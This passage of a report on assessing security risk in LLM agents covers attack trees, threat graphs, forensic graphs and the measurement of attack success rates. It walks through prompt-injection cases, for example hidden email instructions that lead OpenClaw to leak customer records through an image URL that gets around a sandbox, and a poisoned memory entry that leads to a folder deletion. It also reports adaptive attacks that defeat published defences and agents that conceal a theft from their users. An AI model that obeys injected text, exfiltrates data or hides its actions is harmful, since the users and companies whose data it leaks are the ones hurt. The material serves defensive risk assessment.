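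In the third stage, each impact scenario becomes the root of an attack tree. Below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve, then the techniques for achieving each one, then the attack vectors. A vector is a technique applied at a particular place in the system, such as an indirect prompt injection through a supplier's email. Assessors take techniques from published lists, including OWASP's, and use the diagram to find where each could work.

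In the last stage, the assessor rates each vector by comparing the attacker's capability with the skill the vector requires, then judging how likely the attack is to succeed against the existing safeguards. A lookup table combines these two judgments into a likelihood of low, moderate or high. A fraudster needs little skill to hide text in an email, and the office agent has few safeguards against it, so that vector would rate high.

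The assessor works up the tree, giving each objective its highest vector rating, because the attacker will choose the easiest way. The scenario then gets the lowest rating among its objectives, because all of them have to succeed. For example, if injection rates high but getting data out rates low, the scenario rates low. A second table combines this likelihood with the impact to give a risk score from 1 to 9.

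Van hamme and colleagues recommend looking at the result in two ways. The weakest-link view covers only the easiest path, which is what the two rules calculate. The full-surface view covers every feasible vector, because several comparable paths can add up to a serious risk when none stands out. They give a score for the weakest link but describe the full surface only in words.

### The OpenClaw case study

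To demonstrate the method, Van hamme and colleagues modelled a developer who runs an online booking service alone and uses OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, on a personal computer. The developer gives OpenClaw instructions through the messaging service Telegram. The assistant answers customers' emails, runs commands, and can read and change the live database of customers, bookings and invoices. The researchers found seven assets and nine impact scenarios, and rated eight of the scenarios high impact.

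In the most closely examined scenario, a malicious customer emails an attachment with hidden instructions telling the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out. The obvious safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, with no network access. This stops the agent from sending data by command, but OpenClaw's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still email the records. It can also put them in the web address of an image in its Telegram reply. Telegram fetches the image automatically, which delivers the data to the attacker without a click.

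| Scenario | Source | Safeguard | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | Sandbox without network access | 9 | 9 |
| Customer records stolen | Malicious customer | Sandbox, approved list of email recipients, and cleaning of links in replies | 9 | 3 |
| Booking service overloaded | Competitor | Limits on database queries | 9 | 3 |
| Booking records corrupted | Agent's own mistake | Read-only access to the database | 6 | 3 |

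The records can be corrupted without an attacker. Suppose the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent writes a command that omits the word "unpaid" and cancels the paid ones too. Customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment system attempts refunds. The agent would pass Willison's test for this task because no untrusted content is involved. Read-only access would prevent the damage, but it would also stop the agent from doing the task. Van hamme and colleagues suggest requiring human confirmation before a change becomes permanent, which would keep the agent useful.

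The researchers scored a modelled deployment using their own judgement, without attacking it and counting the successes, so the fall from 9 to 3 reflects how much they expect the safeguards to help. The finding about the sandbox is stronger because it follows from where OpenClaw's tools run, which anyone can check. A parts list could easily have shown only that a sandbox was present.

The first row also shows a weakness in weakest-link scoring. Closing one of several ways out must make the theft at least slightly harder, yet the score stays at 9 because another way out is just as easy. A company relying on this score alone might conclude that the sandbox was worthless.

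### Scoring paths in a healthcare system

Nagaraja and Bahsi applied attack trees to a design for a healthcare assistant that uses health records and outside tools to answer questions from patients and clinicians. They considered three possible attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to those records.

They divide each path into preconditions, execution and impact. A precondition is something the attacker must already have achieved, such as taking over a clinician's account. Execution is the attack itself, such as injecting a prompt. They attach impact only to the final goal, to avoid counting the consequences of a stolen account twice when it could serve two goals.

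*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) uses ratings from 1 to 5 and bases each risk's likelihood on the most feasible attack path. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness has a likelihood of 4, because prompt injection takes neither medical knowledge nor special access, and an impact of 5. Multiplying the two gives a score of 20. (Objections to multiplying ratings are covered under severity scores.) An unauthorised procedure requires a prompt injection, rated 4, and usually also a fault in the software that coordinates tasks, rated 2 to 3. The paper gives this path a 3, described as a balance. MATRA's lowest-rating rule would have given 2 or 3, so the choice of rule can change the likelihood even when assessors agree about every step. The paper works through in detail only the goal of interfering with procedures, and its ratings have yet to be tested with outside experts.

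*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* replaces these judgements with numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws. For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi found a similar published flaw and used its exploitability score, which reflects how easily an attacker can use the flaw and has a maximum of about 3.9. Like MATRA, they take the highest score among alternatives and the lowest among steps that must all succeed.

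For prompt injection, they listed five ways to gain control of what reaches the model. These scored 2.84, 3.89, 2.84, 2.07 and 2.22, so the preconditions as a whole scored 3.89. Execution also scored 3.89, and so did the path. They then compared safeguards in different places:

| Safeguards | Preconditions | Execution | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Strengthen one way in | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 |
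| Strengthen all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Strengthen execution only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Strengthen all five ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Strengthening the easiest way in helps only until another becomes the easiest. Guarding the execution step does more, because every way in leads to it. With the office agent, the company has even more reason to concentrate on later steps. Anyone can email the agent, so the fraudster doesn't need to steal an account, and there is no login for the company to strengthen.

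In the last row, adding human approval leaves the path score at 1.62 because the preconditions already set the minimum. Nagaraja and Bahsi regard this as an advantage, since it stops organisations from paying twice for the same reduction. But an attacker usually succeeds less often against two barriers than against the first alone. The score stays the same because of the rule of taking the lowest score, which isn't a good reason to reject an approval step.

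The borrowed scores also do little to distinguish the paths. Of the 15 branches across the three goals, 13 have the same overall severity of 7.5 before any safeguards are applied. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge this and recommend using the scores to compare safeguards, and using the trees to see where each path is weak.

### Graphs of influence and graphs of events

*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, uses a causal threat graph. Each node is a stage in the agent's work or a state of the system, and each arrow is labeled with the attacker's technique and what it requires. Safeguards appear on the arrows they could block. The survey describes five typical paths. In one, the cross-tool pivot, the attacker uses one tool to set up an attack through another, and each action looks harmless by itself. For example, a code tool might write a file that a file reader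 later opens.

The graph has no loops, so an assessor has to draw an agent's loops as a sequence of separate points. For example, when the office agent's memory carries what it read on Monday into its work on Thursday, Monday's model input and Thursday's are separate points, with the stored note between them.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measuring the graph by its privilege escalation distance, the number of arrows on the shortest path from an untrusted input to a privileged action. On a simple graph of the office agent, one arrow leads from the outside email to the model and another from the model to the email tool, so the distance is 2. Adding an approval step makes it 3. The distance is quick to calculate and shows when a new tool has created a shortcut. However, each arrow normally counts as one, so an approval step adds the same distance whether the approver reads every attachment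 or clicks "yes" without looking. The distance also doesn't reflect the number of paths, and the graph's arrows have no probabilities attached.

While these trees and graphs describe what could happen, Agent-BOM is for working out what did happen. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and other universities, introduces it. Agent-BOM is named after the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, and joins such a list to a record of the agent's work. One layer of its graph holds lasting parts, such as the model, tools and long-term memory, and the other holds passing states, including goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. Arrows show which states led to others and which parts they used, and labels record facts such as whether a source was trustworthy or a user confirmed an action.

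An investigator starts from something suspicious, traces backwards to its origin and forwards to its effects, then checks the labels to decide whether the agent broke a rule. In one test on OpenClaw, the attacker sent the agent a command to delete its working folder, disguised as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule to memory as a user preference, then retrieved it in a later session and deleted the folder. The graph linked the deletion to the original message in the earlier session. If a contract leaked from the office agent, an investigator could trace the outgoing email back to a poisoned note, then trace forwards from the note to any other messages it had influenced.

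Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on four attack scenarios they set up themselves, so they knew what to look for. The scenarios show that the graph can represent complicated attacks, but they don't measure how often an investigator would find an unfamiliar attack or wrongly flag a harmless action. The method also assumes that the logs are free of tampering and cover memory, tool use and the assembly of the model's input. An assessor can still use a reconstructed path to correct an attack tree, since a real incident may have followed a route missing from the tree.

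### Calculating the chance of a theft

Once the company has a probability for each step, it can estimate how much a safeguard would reduce the chance of harm. Suppose the fraudster can hide an instruction in an email or in a document that an employee saves to a company folder. The figures below are invented and separate from the tester's 8%.

| Step | Email route | Document route |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the hidden instruction | 0.02 | 0.01 |
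| It then opens a contract | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It then sends the contract out | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the whole route works | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

All three steps have to succeed, so the company multiplies their probabilities. The email route works once in 200 attempts on average, and the document route once in 400.

If the fraudster tries each route once, the chance that at least one works depends on how the routes are related. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.995 × 0.9975, so the chance that at least one works is about 0.0075. If the document route works only when the email route also works, trying it adds nothing, and the chance stays at 0.005. If the two never work on the same occasion, their chances add up to exactly 0.0075, which is only slightly higher than under independence because two independent rare events seldom coincide. The company can therefore report a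 range of 0.005 to 0.0075 without knowing how the routes are related.

Suppose the company can afford only one safeguard. A better email filter would halve the probability of the first step on the email route, from 0.02 to 0.01. Restricting outgoing attachments would cut the probability of the last step from 0.5 to 0.05 on both routes, because both use the email tool.

| Safeguard | Email route | Document route | At least one works, if independent | Range for any dependence |
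|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.005 to 0.0075 |
| Email filter | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.0025 to 0.005 |
| Attachment restriction | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.00075 | 0.0005 to 0.00075 |

The filter reduces the chance of a theft by about a third, and the restriction reduces it by 90%. The restriction is more effective however the routes are related, because its worst case of 0.00075 is well below the filter's best case of 0.0025.

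The comparison is a little unfair, since one safeguard halves a step and the other cuts a step to a tenth. But a safeguard's location also matters. Even a perfect email filter would leave the document route at 0.0025. Halving the shared last step would halve both routes and bring the total to just under 0.0038, which is better than halving the first step of only one route.

The weakest-link rules would lead to the wrong choice of safeguard here. They take the higher of the two first-step probabilities, 0.02, and then the lowest value along the path, which is also 0.02. The attachment restriction lowers the last step to 0.05, but the lowest value is still 0.02, so the result doesn't change. The email filter lowers the result to 0.01, so it looks like the only safeguard that helps.

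This happens because the chance that the least likely step works is only an upper limit on the chance that the whole path works, and the chance that the best single path works is only a lower limit on the chance that at least one path does. Van hamme and colleagues concede that their rules may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. The rules are still useful when an assessor has only low, moderate and high ratings, because ordinal ratings can't validly be multiplied. The assessor should also count how many paths each safeguard interrupts, which would have favoured the attachment restriction.

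### Step values depend on earlier steps

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each one is the chance that the step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose that in the company's logs, the agent sends a contract to an unfamiliar address in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks. Using 0.001 for the last step of the email route would give a probability of 0.00001 for the whole route, which is 500 times too low. The agent has no reason to send contracts to strangers in ordinary tasks, but it does have one after it has followed the fraudster's instruction and opened a contract.

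The same mistake can make a safeguard look much more effective than it is. Suppose the company has a second copy of the same model check outgoing messages, and in a separate test this checker misses 10% of malicious ones. Multiplying the email route's probability by 0.1 would lower it from 0.005 to 0.0005. But the malicious messages that reach the checker come from instructions that have already worked on one copy of the model, and the same wording may work on the other. If the checker misses 80% of those messages, the probability falls only to 0.004. A checker that works differently, such as a fixed list of permitted addresses, is less likely to fail for the same reason.

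Values can also differ between routes. The office agent might trust a document from a company folder more than a stranger's email, and so be more likely to follow all the instructions in it. The company would then need a value above 0.5 for the later steps of the document route. Testers can estimate these values by recording how far each attempted attack gets, then dividing the number of attacks that passed a step by the number that reached it.

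### Paths that nobody has listed

The total of 0.0075 covers only the two routes the company thought of. An extra route can raise the chance that at least one works but never lower it. So if the step values are right, 0.0075 is the minimum chance of success for an attacker who tries every route.

Unlisted paths matter most after the company has fixed the listed ones. Suppose the agent can also leak a contract by copying its text into a calendar invitation, with a probability of 0.004 that is independent of the other routes. The attachment restriction then lowers the true total from about 0.0115 to about 0.0047. This removes about 59% of the risk, although the company believes it has removed 90%. Most of the remaining risk comes from a route that isn't in the company's calculation, and a fraudster whose emails stop working has a reason to look for it.

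Van hamme and colleagues accept that a tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the published lists it draws on. But they argue that the structure makes gaps easy to fill, because a newly discovered technique has an obvious place under one of the objectives. The company could add the calendar to "send the contract outside the company" and see at once that it affects both the email and document routes. Until then, it should describe 0.00075 as the chance of theft through known paths only.

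The company can block some unlisted paths by placing safeguards at points that every path must pass through. An inbox filter would miss attacks that arrive through documents, and a restriction on email would miss those that use the calendar. Removing the agent's access to contracts would block every path to this theft, listed or not.

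## Attack success rates and what they show

The step values in an attack path have to come from somewhere. Usually they come from a test in which people attack the agent and count how often they succeed. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. In the tester's trial of the fictional office agent, 40 of 500 emails with hidden instructions hijacked it, which gives a rate of 8%. (As before, all figures about the company are invented.)

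### What goes into the fraction

The tester had to make five decisions before calculating the attack success rate. Changing any of them could have changed the 8% result, even with the same agent.

| Choice | What the tester did | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hid orders to send out a contract in routine email | Ordering the agent to send a harmless message instead |
| Attacks | Used 500 emails with known kinds of wording | Writing new emails for this particular agent |
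| Attempts | Sent each email once | Sending each email ten times and counting any success |
| Defences | Left the agent as it runs at work | Adding an email filter |
| Judge | Checked the mail server's log | Asking a language model whether the attack worked |

The choice of denominator can greatly change an attack success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed the contest in which the public tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. Contestants could try an attack, see the agent's response, and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions succeeded. They calculated their success rate from attempts, which include every failed draft.

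Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate in the contest, but at least one attack worked in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The second figure is higher because it counts a scenario as broken if any of the many persistent attackers succeeded even once.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published attack success rates measure the share of goals achieved, and that a goal may count as achieved if just one of many attempts succeeds. They studied jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model produce something it should refuse, but the arithmetic also applies to agents. In one study they examined, researchers reported an 89% success rate for their own method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 tries at each harmful request and the older one had a single scored try.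 A method that succeeds 1% of the time on a request has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older Meta model, 50 times each, without any jailbreak. With responses set to be very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model in about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition alone did almost as well as the best method.

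Some of the requests were not harmful either, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. An agent test has the same problem if it counts sending an innocuous email as a successful attack.

### Judging success

A mail server's log shows whether an agent sent a contract outside the company, but it is harder to establish whether the agent's reply hid the theft from its user. Dziemian and colleagues measured both. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model rated the final reply on criteria such as concealment. An attack counted as successful only if it passed both checks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those cases also met the criteria for the reply, so its attack success rate was 8.5%. A company that has lost its contracts would count the theft whether or not the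 agent concealed it, so 16% is closer to the figure it needs.

Judges make mistakes, and these distort low rates the most. The rate a tester should expect to measure is:

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose 2% of attacks on the office agent succeed, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly counts 5% of the failed attacks as successes. The measured success rate will be 6.7% (1.8% from real successes and 4.9% from failures), so most of the reported successes will be false.

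The same judge can also make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet it produces rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because most of its errors are false alarms on the first and missed successes on the second. Anyone comparing two suppliers' agents should therefore check the judge's errors on each agent separately.

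Ghosh and colleagues checked their judge, a language model, against human labels on 99 outputs. It matched the human score exactly in 77% of cases and scored slightly too low on average. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise testers to rely where they can on hard evidence, such as network records and file changes, and never to let the system under test grade itself. Where a model must be the judge, they suggest that people review 10–20% of its decisions.

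### Companion measures and useful work

Dehghantanha and Homayoun define several other measures that testers can calculate from an agent's logs. The unsafe action rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent violates policy. The policy adherence rate is the share of its actions that comply with policy. Suppose the office agent goes through 100 scenarios, takes ten actions in each, and breaks a rule once in each of eight scenarios. Its supplier could truthfully advertise either an unsafe action rate of 8% or a policy adherence rate of 99.2%, since 992 of the 1,000 actions complied.

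Their scenarios include ordinary work as well as attacks. The unsafe action rate can therefore include cases where an agent attaches the whole contracts folder to a reply without a fraudster prompting it, which an attack success rate would miss. The out-of-role action rate is narrower and measures the share of actions that the agent's role doesn't allow. If it rises, someone may have compromised the agent or written its role badly.

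Another measure, time to contain, is how long an incident lasts before an operator or an automatic switch stops it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest measuring it in drills, for example by setting off a harmless endless loop, and reporting the slowest cases as well as the median. Two agents with the same attack success rate could have very different containment times, and a hijacked agent can send out far more contracts in six hours than in six seconds.

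None of these measures shows whether the agent still does its job. An agent that ignores all its email can't be hijacked through it. Here are some invented results for different versions of the office agent:

| Version | Test attacks that succeed | Ordinary emails answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8% | 95% |
| Moderate filter | 3% | 93% |
| Strict filter | 1% | 70% |
| Agent switched off | 0% | 0% |

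The moderate filter prevents most of the hijackings with little effect on the agent's work. The strict filter would stop two more attacks in every hundred, but the agent would answer 46 fewer of its 200 daily emails correctly. If the company saw only the middle column, it would choose the strict filter or switch the agent off.

The tester should also measure how much useful work the agent does during attacks. An agent might ignore the fraudster's instruction but also leave the supplier's question unanswered, which would let an attacker disrupt the company without hijacking the agent. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure usefulness when they tested safeguards, although safeguards may reduce it.

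### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 2% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

But that holds only for the erratic kind of agent described earlier, which has the same chance of giving way every time. Call each combination of an attack and a task a case. If 2% of cases always fail to resist and the rest never do, the figure stays at 2% however many attempts the attacker makes. Many situations lie in between:

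| What lies behind the 2% | 1 attempt per case | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case has a 2% chance | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| One case in ten has a 20% chance, the rest have none | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| One case in fifty always succeeds, the rest never do | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If the average attack success rate across a set of test cases is 2%, the share of cases in which at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds can be anywhere from 2% to 87%. Testers need to run each case repeatedly to narrow this range.

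Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect in jailbreak experiments when they made a model's responses more random. The share of requests that succeeded on a single try stayed at about 20% across most settings, but the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because more requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one.

CAISI's *Technical Blog* reports that attacks using five malicious tasks on an agent succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If every case had had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, success within 25 attempts would have been practically certain. The cases must therefore have differed a great deal, and some resisted all 25 attempts.

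The figure a company needs depends on how often an attacker can try. A fraudster can send the office agent the same email every day at almost no cost, so the success rate after many attempts is more relevant. If the company blocked any sender after one suspicious message, the rate for a single attempt would be more useful, at least until the fraudster opened new email accounts.

### When no attack succeeds

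If a tester tries 300 injections and none works, the true success rate could still be close to 1%. At that rate, 300 independent trials would all fail about 5% of the time, so 1% is roughly the upper limit at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so the tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row to bring it down to 0.1%. The difference matters against a persistent attacker, because 100 independent attempts at a 1% success rate have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

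The 300 trials also have to be independent. If the tester ran 20 wordings 15 times each, and the agent always responds to the same wording in the same way, there were only 20 independent trials. The upper limit is then about 14%, as in the earlier test of 20 emails.

Results above zero need a range too. For 40 successes in 500 independent trials (8%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 11%. Small changes are hard to detect with a range that wide. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest flagging any update that raises the unsafe action rate by more than two percentage points on any type of attack. Elsewhere, they give 100 trials per type as an example. If the true rate were 8% both before and after the update, two sets of 100 independent trials would show a rise that large by chance about a quarter of the time.

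A narrow interval can still mislead. For agents that use tools, Dziemian and colleagues report a rate of 4.82%, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because contestants made so many attempts, but they chose their own targets, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Another contest with different people could easily produce a rate outside the interval. Similarly, the 1% limit from 300 failed injections applies only to injections like the ones the tester tried.

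### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Researchers at ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024, and it became one of the leading tests for agent hijacking. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each test, an agent works on a legitimate task for its user and comes across data that contains an injected task. If it completes the injected task, the agent counts as hijacked. Anyone can run the same tests, so researchers can compare agents and defences, but developers can also prepare for attacks they have already seen.

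In January 2025, CAISI showed how much the success rate depends on the attacks used. It used AgentDojo to test an agent built on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model using some of the workspace tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on other workspace tasks they had held back. Because those tasks were held back, the result can't be due to wording that fitted only a few test items. The new attacks also worked well in AgentDojo's other three settings.

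In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried such attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

Their automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next proposal. In one version, a language model suggested changes to the most promising attacks. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. These are some of their results for prompt injection:

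| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off text so the model knows what to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag malicious text | Above 90% |
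| PIGuard | Also uses a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool requests | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. The office agent's risk register lists markers around outside text, a safeguard much like Spotlighting. If the tester tried only familiar attacks on this safeguard, the company might conclude that it had almost solved the problem.

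The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios and defences, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. A company that tests its systems only with automated attacks may therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they gave the attackers a great deal of computing power and, in some tests, the detector's own confidence scores. The high success rates therefore don't measure an ordinary fraudster's chance of success. They did not study how few resources an attack would need. They also used different tests for different defences, so the table can't show which defence is best. They still think detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attacks. A company could reasonably keep its filter for that purpose while assuming that a determined attacker will get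 past it.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a month-long contest in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models. The 44 scenarios simulated jobs in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. Contestants tried to make the agents leak private information, adopt forbidden objectives, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. An automated judge ruled first, and experts from British and American government institutes handled appeals that needed closer review.

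More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every type of behaviour the organisers tested. Attacks through outside data had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap was wider for prohibited actions, at 36.8% compared with 4.2%. Contestants chose their own methods and targets, so part of the gap may reflect which contestants tried which attacks. Still, a company that tests its email agent only by typing malicious requests into a chat window could badly underestimate the risk.

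The overall attack success rate was 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. The organisers defined the rate by user sessions rather than attempts, which probably explains most of the difference.

The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. With one attack per type of behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20–60% of the types. With ten attacks per type, most models came close to 100%. The attacks had already worked on at least one model, so these figures show what someone with a good collection of attacks could do. A newcomer's first ten attempts would probably succeed much less often.

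The later contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed covered only attacks through outside data. The 464 contestants could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are among the newest results that compare many models, but they are not independent of the developers. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, and these companies and Amazon helped design the scenarios and had models in the contest. The models date from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones.

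Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack, since real attackers would know less about the agent. This is only partly convincing, because the rates are averages that include beginners' failed drafts, and a skilled attacker could do much better than average. One contestant developed a template that, with small changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

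When the researchers replayed successful attacks, running up to 2,679 on each model, success rates were much higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 8.5% to 45%. The attacks most effective against other models were the 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. They succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks taken from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Testing only with attacks collected from weak models will therefore make strong models look safer than they are.

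The difference between the 27.1% success rate for indirect attacks in the first contest and the 0.5–8.5% in the second does not establish that agents became much safer within a year. The first contest divided successes by sessions and the second by attempts. The second also usually required the agent to conceal the attack, and it used different models and scenarios. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly, and these two rates do not meet the first condition.

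The replayed attacks allow a better comparison. They succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 45% of the time on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 16% figure may understate Gemini 3 Pro's vulnerability, because the model was not in the contest and nobody had developed any of the attacks against it. CAISI describes AI security evaluation as a continuously moving target, and the organisers hope to hold new contests every quarter.

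### Inserting an attack partway through

When an attack fails, the tester often can't tell what stopped it. Suppose a tester puts a malicious document in a company folder to make the office agent send out a contract, and the agent never does. The model may have recognised the trick, or the file search may never have found the document. In the second case, the tester has learned nothing about how the model would respond to it.

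Ghosh and colleagues designed a method called Agent Red Teaming via Probes to separate these possibilities. They treat the agent as a set of parts that pass information to each other. An injection probe inserts test content at one point in this flow, such as in search results, as if the agent had found it there. Evaluation probes then measure the effect at one or more later points.

They used it in the case study of NVIDIA's research assistant described earlier. The assistant summarises its sources, revises the summary and writes a final report. They placed test content either in the user's request or in the search results. After each of the three stages, a program or a language model scored the content's effect from 0 for no effect to 1 for full success.

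| Where the test content entered | Mean score after the first summary | Mean score in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The later stages more than halved the effect of malicious search results but did not reduce the effect of harmful requests from the user. Testing only the final report would have missed this difference. The difference suggests that developers should deal with harmful requests early, because the later stages won't filter them out.

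These scores are averages that include partial credit, so they are not attack success rates. Some attacks could score 0.5 for partial success, such as getting a planted link into the report without the user's details filled in. A mean of 0.17 could therefore come from 17 complete successes in 100 runs, or from 34 partial ones. The mean also doesn't show the worst cases. When Ghosh and colleagues told the assistant not to include unrelated links or text, the mean score in the scenarios they retested fell by about half, but at least one attack in each scenario still succeeded completely.

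The office agent's tester could insert malicious text into the results of a file search, then check the agent's plan, its request to open a contract and its outgoing mail. If a contract left the company in 30% of these runs, the attack would have a 30% success rate once the agent had read the text. The overall risk also depends on how often the agent reads it. If the file search returned the malicious document in 5% of relevant tasks, the chance of theft per relevant task would be 30% of 5%, or 1.5%.

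### From a test rate to a real-world probability

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining a quantity before measuring it. The definition should state what counts as success, what range of goals attackers have, and what attackers know and can do. The company wants to know the chance that a real fraudster's email will make the office agent send out a contract. The tester's 8% estimates that chance only if the test emails resemble the ones fraudsters send.

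Suppose 400 of the 500 test emails contained blunt commands and 8 of them worked, a rate of 2%. The other 100 disguised the instruction as part of a normal business procedure and 32 worked, a rate of 32%. Together they give the overall rate of 8%. The success rate in real use would be 5% if one attack in ten used a disguise, and 29% if nine in ten did. Fraudsters can find out what works, so the mix is likely to shift towards disguised instructions. The company should therefore ask for a separate rate for each kind of attack, so that it can recalculate the overall rate as it learns what attackers are sending.

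The tested agent must also have the same model, tools, permissions and defences as the deployed one, along with a realistic memory, and it must not behave differently because it recognises a test. Dziemian and colleagues found that replayed attacks worked on the model Kimi K2 35% of the time when it answered directly and 30% when it reasoned first. Whether a model reasons first can therefore affect the result, and a company might not think to record that setting.

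The company needs to know how often an attacker can try, whether they see the agent's response, and whether they can change the attack before trying again. A fraudster who gets a reply from the office agent learns from every failed email. The test should give attackers the same opportunities. Otherwise, the company should treat the result as the success rate for attackers who don't learn. It should also correct the measured rate for the judge's errors, particularly when that rate is close to the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

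A rate that meets all these conditions is still only the chance that a single attempt succeeds. To work out the chance of a successful attack in a year, the company also needs an estimate of how many attempts it will face.

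## Severity scores and risk matrices

A company that cannot estimate how many attacks its agent will face can still rate the likelihood of an attack as low, medium or high, and rate its impact the same way. A risk matrix is a table that converts each pair of ratings into an overall level of risk. The fictional company with the office agent might use the one below. (Its boundaries are invented, like all figures about the company.)

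| Chance within a year | Loss under €10,000 | Loss of €10,000 to €1 million | Loss above €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Medium | High | High |
| 10–50% | Low | Medium | High |
| Below 10% | Low | Low | Medium |

### Risks in the wrong order

Suppose there is a 9% chance this year that a fraudster steals contracts, at a cost of €900,000, and a 12% chance that the agent sends a supplier the wrong payment date, at a cost of €12,000. The theft has a low likelihood and a medium impact, so it is rated low overall. The wrong date is medium on both scales, so it is rated medium. Anyone following the matrix would therefore deal with the wrong date first, even though its expected loss is only €1,440, while the theft's is €81,000, about 56 times as much.

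*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) reports that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. In the company's matrix, the middle cell alone covers expected losses from €1,000 to €500,000.

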